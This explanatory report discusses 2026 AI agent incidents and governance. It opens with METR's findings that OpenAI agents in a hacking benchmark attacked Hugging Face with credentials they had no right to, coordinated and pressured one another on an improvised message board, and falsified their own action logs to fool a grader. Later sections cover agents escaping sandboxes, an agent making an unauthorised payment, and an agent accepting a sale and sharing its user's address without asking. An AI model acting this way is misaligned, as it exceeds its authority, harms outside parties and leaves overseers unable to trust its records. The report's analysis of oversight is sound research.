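| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the practice program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels closely, but the labels suggest that OpenAI's description of agents looking for solutions online leaves out the most common motive.

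OpenAI hadn't set up a grader that read the agents' records, though the agents attacked a real company to get around one. METR believes the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

### What the recorded reasoning supports

The records include what the agents wrote before each action. METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, which contradicts an earlier suggestion by Fortune (2026) that they may not have considered the work cheating. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

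Most of these agents also probably did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the exercise. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking the company was an intended part of its task. One agent described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach artifact". METR read only a sample of records for this question, so a few agents may still have made that mistake.

Some agents did hold back. They had some grasp of ethical limits but applied them very unevenly. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. A third found an email account it could use and asked the message board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third agent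 complied.

None of the agents warned a person. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered it. One wrote that there was no user to notify, and another that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others posted their concerns on the message board. A clear way to contact a human might have helped the few agents that considered warning someone, but it wouldn't have changed what the hundreds of others did.

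At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, and nearly all of the reasoning about them concerned the automated grader. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. These findings matter for judging the agents' motives, but an entry altered to fool a grader can also mislead people who rely on the same records to investigate an incident.

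METR's evidence has limits. The records were so long that its team had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that they misled it. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account and limited the number of direct quotations, though METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes.

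### Rewarded cheating, instructions and cooperation

The explanation with the most direct support is that training rewarded the model for cheating. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating had increased during training. In one of these runs, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also increased. This evidence comes only from OpenAI, because METR didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour. The increase doesn't prove that rewards caused it, although OpenAI identified specific cases in which the model cheated and earned a reward.

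ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. Both findings fit the inequality above, because an agent that can't succeed by permitted means has the most to gain from breaking its limits.

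Unclear authorisation explains less here than it did in the shutdown tests. The instructions clearly stated that agents should use only the intended flaw and would fail if they used another approach. An agent's instructions became less clear once it reached the board, where other agents sent it requests and assignments. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this training carried over to the improvised board. An agent may have treated messages from other agents much like messages from a user. If so, the attack was somewhat like prompt injection, except that no outsider had planted the instructions.

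Cooperation also complicates the theory of instrumental subgoals. The agents gathered credentials, computers and internet access, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. But they were surprisingly willing to give up their own runs. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash them or ruin their chance of passing, so that the others could learn about the grader. Agents called recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and pressured the reluctant ones. One agent wrote "Sacrifice rational" after hesitating, even though it had a very large budget left.

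Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Others helped when they expected nothing in return, and one called this altruistic. An agent trying only to raise its own score, or one with a strong drive to protect itself, wouldn't do that. The theory fits better if the group counts as the agent and each run as an expendable part of it. Limiting what one agent can do on its own may therefore not be enough if agents can find one another.

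### Other incidents of 2026

Headlines about agents "escaping" lump together two kinds of failure. In one, the agent meets a restriction and gets around it, as with the missing internet connection in ExploitGym. In the other, the developers run the agent in an environment they wrongly believe is closed.

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July seems to belong mostly to the second kind. According to Anadolu Agency, its models breached three real organisations during evaluations that had been set up incorrectly, though Calcalist described the models as having breached their testing environments. An agent told to break into a practice target, and given a real one by mistake, might reasonably take it for part of the exercise. Checking the network before the test begins would do more to prevent this than better instructions or training. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also reported agents that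 escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, so incorrect setup doesn't explain all of its incidents.

A case at OpenAI on 13 May falls between the two. An agent couldn't find a file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face with a login credential that someone else had accidentally made public. It had permission to use the internet in a controlled way, so it didn't have to break out of anything. But being able to reach a website didn't give it permission to use another person's account there, just as finding an employer's card doesn't give the hotel agent permission to charge it.

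In the autumn, researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had been active on DseWiki, a German-language site about programming, since mid-May. The agents had made over 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks. It responded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents and that it was past time to define one.

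*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI then began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six incidents in September. OpenAI added four in October and rated two of them critical. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (Preda, 2026) reports that the October incidents included an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment and an agent that downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. AI graders had missed some of the misconduct. If such a grader also sets the reward in training, it can teach the next model to repeat that misconduct.

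The public record of these incidents is probably incomplete. OpenAI took months to discover and disclose the two critical ones. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing and had disclosed only 27 of these cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegation, and Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety.

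Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also broken their limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR also cites a report by AISI on unsanctioned behaviour during cybersecurity tests, and notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. These counts can't show which company's agents misbehave most often, because companies that search their records more carefully will find more incidents, and companies that run more agents will probably have more to find.

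### How closely the tests resemble ordinary use

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The setup was certainly unusual, and most users will never run anything like it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It gave them hacking tasks and switched off the software that normally blocks such dangerous requests.

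OpenAI also repeated the test with the scaffold and standing instructions from its products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record that OpenAI tried. These results suggest that the scaffold matters a great deal, as it did for asking questions and resisting prompt injection. But OpenAI was testing its own products, and it designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong.

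But the earliest warning sign came from office work. The agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May was doing a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't retrieve offline. Four days later, another agent left the first known note asking its peers for help, because it needed a file from a protein database. Broken links, missing files and expired passwords are common in ordinary work, and agents will often run into them with nobody watching.

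A hundredfold reduction may also leave a considerable risk, depending on how often agents get into such situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent without the added protections would break a restriction in 5% of the tasks it can't complete properly. With them, it would do so in 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If users gave such agents a million of these tasks, the agents would still break a restriction in about 500.

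## How much autonomy to grant, and who answers for the result

Developers can limit what an agent does on its own without making it less capable. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers let it operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised.

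### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. To show that an agent's ability doesn't determine its level, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request at all five levels. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
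|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, leaves the reading to the agent and keeps the data analysis. Either can take on a task. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks which literature to explore further. The user can comment or pause it, but can't take over. |
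| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data. It turns to the user for a password or to confirm the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its log or switch it off. |

The levels differ most when something blocks the agent. At level 2, it reports that an article is behind a paywall and lets the user decide what to do. At level 5, it has to solve the problem or find another approach by itself. Missing files first led OpenAI's agents to look for a way onto the internet, so level 5 removes the user's help when an agent may be most likely to break its limits.

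Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for their own use, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

Data from real use also suggest that autonomy depends on more than ability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. This growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so users' growing trust and changes to the product probably contributed.

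Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement until it passed. This test doesn't separate autonomy from ability as cleanly as the definition does. A better model might need less help to pass, and so move up a level, even if its developers hadn't changed when it consults the user.

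### Approval before each action

Requiring approval before every action seems to be the safest way to use an agent, because the user sees each command before it runs and can stop it, whether the agent misunderstood the request or followed a planted instruction. Auto-GPT worked this way except in its continuous mode, and Claude Code later did so by default until August 2026.

But approval protects the user only if they read the command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That may be sensible, since most commands are harmless. But when Claude Code presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. The difference suggests that users give plans more thought, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

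Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was about. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage. Anthropic then ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action. The counts below are calculated from Anthropic's published figures.

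| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command, the testers would have caught only six dangerous commands that auto mode missed, and 110 would still have got through. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

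These people weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve", and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its own product. The true rate for someone protecting a company's database may well be higher. Willison (2026), commenting under the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests wear people down but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He also notes that auto mode missed 11% of the commands, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

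Many users avoid permission requests by granting standing permission. In June 2026, Anthropic found that nearly half of those using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules let an agent run any Python program, and therefore do almost anything the user could do on that computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

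In its earlier study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that governments shouldn't require approval of every action, and should focus on whether a person can monitor the agent and step in.

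The interruptions are only modest evidence of good oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow or excessive. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And watching an agent helps only if there is time to react, which is not always the case, since PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

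### The keyboard sale

Standing permission can also cover more than the user had in mind. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, was using Meta's agent Muse to answer buyers on Facebook Marketplace, where he had listed a keyboard for CA$15. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup for that evening.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the visit from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27, he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available and didn't know anyone was coming. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name before telling Robb what had happened.

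Robb said at first that he hadn't approved any of this. But SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that, after going through the records with Meta, he said he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked for permission to send messages to buyers. The messages followed a template that included his address, which he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer. Meta said it had found no breach of the privacy rules he had set.

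Robb had given permission for a type of action, sending messages, but one message might answer a question about the keyboard while another might close the sale. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports that Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. After Robb chose "Always", apparently no further check applied when a message committed him to something.

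The Kasbah agents at MIT also sold second-hand goods without asking their users about each offer, but the users first set a minimum price. Muse could have a similar limit, and could be required to ask before it accepted an offer or gave out an address. The requirement to ask would be harder to enforce than a minimum price, because the software would have to recognise an acceptance in ordinary conversation. Robb suggested a simpler improvement, labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse" for the buyer's benefit.

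### Tools instead of agents

Some people argue that developers shouldn't build systems that act on their own at all. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as an alternative in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), his critique of an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Both an agent and a tool AI calculate which action would best achieve some objective. The agent then carries it out, while the tool AI explains the recommended action, its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. He thought that even a very powerful AI could work this way.

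The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn such tools into agents. A person who must review every recommendation slows the system down, so a competitor who removes that person gains an advantage. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to learn from, and those choices should improve its answers too.

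Developers have largely behaved as Gwern predicted. They connected language models to browsers and payment services soon after the models became useful, and they now advertise how long agents can work alone. Gwern's economic argument also resembles the case companies make for delegation. Anthropic reports that people using auto mode on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), though some of that difference may exist because these users were already more productive.

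Anthropic also argues for delegation on safety grounds. Among sessions its monitoring flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups may have involved different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

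The 97% approval rate is a problem for Karnofsky's proposal too. If a user accepts nearly every recommendation, the tool is effectively making the decisions. But his tool would explain its reasons and offer alternatives, which is closer to presenting a plan than to asking permission for one command. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives some reason to think people would use those explanations and alternatives.

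Market pressure alone doesn't make it wise to build agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risk to people rises as they give up more control to agents. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code without constraints set in advance. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. They favour agents that remain partly under human control.

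Feng and colleagues are slightly more permissive. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that it could be justified in a closed environment. That exception looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have got out of such an environment and attacked Hugging Face. Mitchell and colleagues' alternative also has a weakness, because a person with formal control may approve dangerous actions without reading them.

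Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues propose a system that doesn't pursue goals in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they call it "Scientist AI". One part of it would develop theories to explain data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. It could help researchers directly, or it could check the actions of an ordinary agent. If the agent proposed action a in context c, the check would block it whenever

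P(harm | a, c) > τ

where τ is the highest risk that people are willing to accept.

Auto mode's classifier has a similar role in a scaffold, though it is much more limited. Using Scientist AI as a check would avoid part of Gwern's economic objection, because the agent wouldn't have to wait for a person. But Scientist AI would have to accurately estimate the consequences of a very capable agent's actions. If Gwern is right that acting makes a system more intelligent, a checker that doesn't act may have trouble keeping up with the agent.

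### Agents and the law of agency

When a human agent, such as an estate agent or an employee, acts for someone else, called the principal, the law of agency helps settle who is responsible. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt uses this law, along with economists' work on delegation, to analyse AI agents. They raise many of the same problems as human agents. An agent may know things that the principal doesn't, use its discretion badly, serve someone else's interests or pass the work to another agent.

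Under the rules on authority, a human agent who exceeds their instructions can still commit the principal to a deal if the principal gave the other party good reason to think the agent had permission. The keyboard's buyer could have made a similar argument, since the acceptance came from Robb's own account and the buyer couldn't reliably tell when software was writing.

The comparison with a human agent fails on liability. A human agent who exceeds their authority may owe the principal compensation, but Muse owns nothing and can't be sued. American agency law generally treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI agents. A commission or the threat of dismissal has no obvious equivalent for a language model, and people may be unable to monitor an agent that acts very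 quickly for reasons they can't interpret. He calls for more visibility into what agents do and for liability rules that suit them.

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Shavit and colleagues, divides the duties among three parties. The *model developer* trains the model, the *system deployer* builds and runs the product, and the *user* sets the agent a task. One company may have more than one of these roles. In the paper's example, an agent asked for help with a Japanese cheesecake buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let it spend money. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

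It is hard to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user should answer for what an agent does. When an agent deleted PocketOS's data, Anthropic had developed the model, Cursor had deployed the agent, and PocketOS was the user and had created the access token. Any of the three might have prevented the deletion, and so might Railway, which hosted the data but did not develop, deploy or use the agent.

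### What developers disclose

Dividing responsibility works better when each party can find out what the others have done. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. They checked eight safety-related items for each agent and found none for 135 of the 240 items.

| Information the researchers couldn't find | Agents, out of 30 |
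|---|---|
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 26 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| Information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A default practice of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |
| A way to stop the agent while it works | 4 |

Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items. An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, because the researchers used only public sources and companies' replies. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

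Missing information is a particular problem when several companies contribute to one agent. A business using HubSpot's Breeze, for example, sets up its own agents on a platform that runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every way the business will use them, and the business can't inspect the model. Once deployed, these agents can start work automatically and run at level 5. Staufer and colleagues found that such platforms often leave safeguards to the customer, who may know the least about how the model behaves.

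### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An American court has begun to consider who is acting when an agent uses a website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Staufer and colleagues rated Comet at levels 4 to 5 and found no safety evaluation of it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of secretly accessing customers' accounts and ignoring requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also alleged that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

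In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a law against computer hacking. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that to win under that law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity itself intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Amazon also has to show that Perplexity obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000.

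On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. It held that Perplexity's users were the ones who "accessed" Amazon through the agent, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop there. The ruling treats the agent as an instrument of its user, much as agency law treats other software. The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

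The reasoning depends on who gave the instruction, even if the agent chose every later step. That helped Perplexity here but could hurt users in other cases. If an agent counts as its user when it enters a website, a company might argue that the user is also responsible for what the agent does there, including steps the user never saw.

The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The decision concerned only the temporary ban, and Amazon's lawsuit can continue in the federal court in San Francisco. Neither ruling settled who would have to pay if Comet ordered the wrong product.
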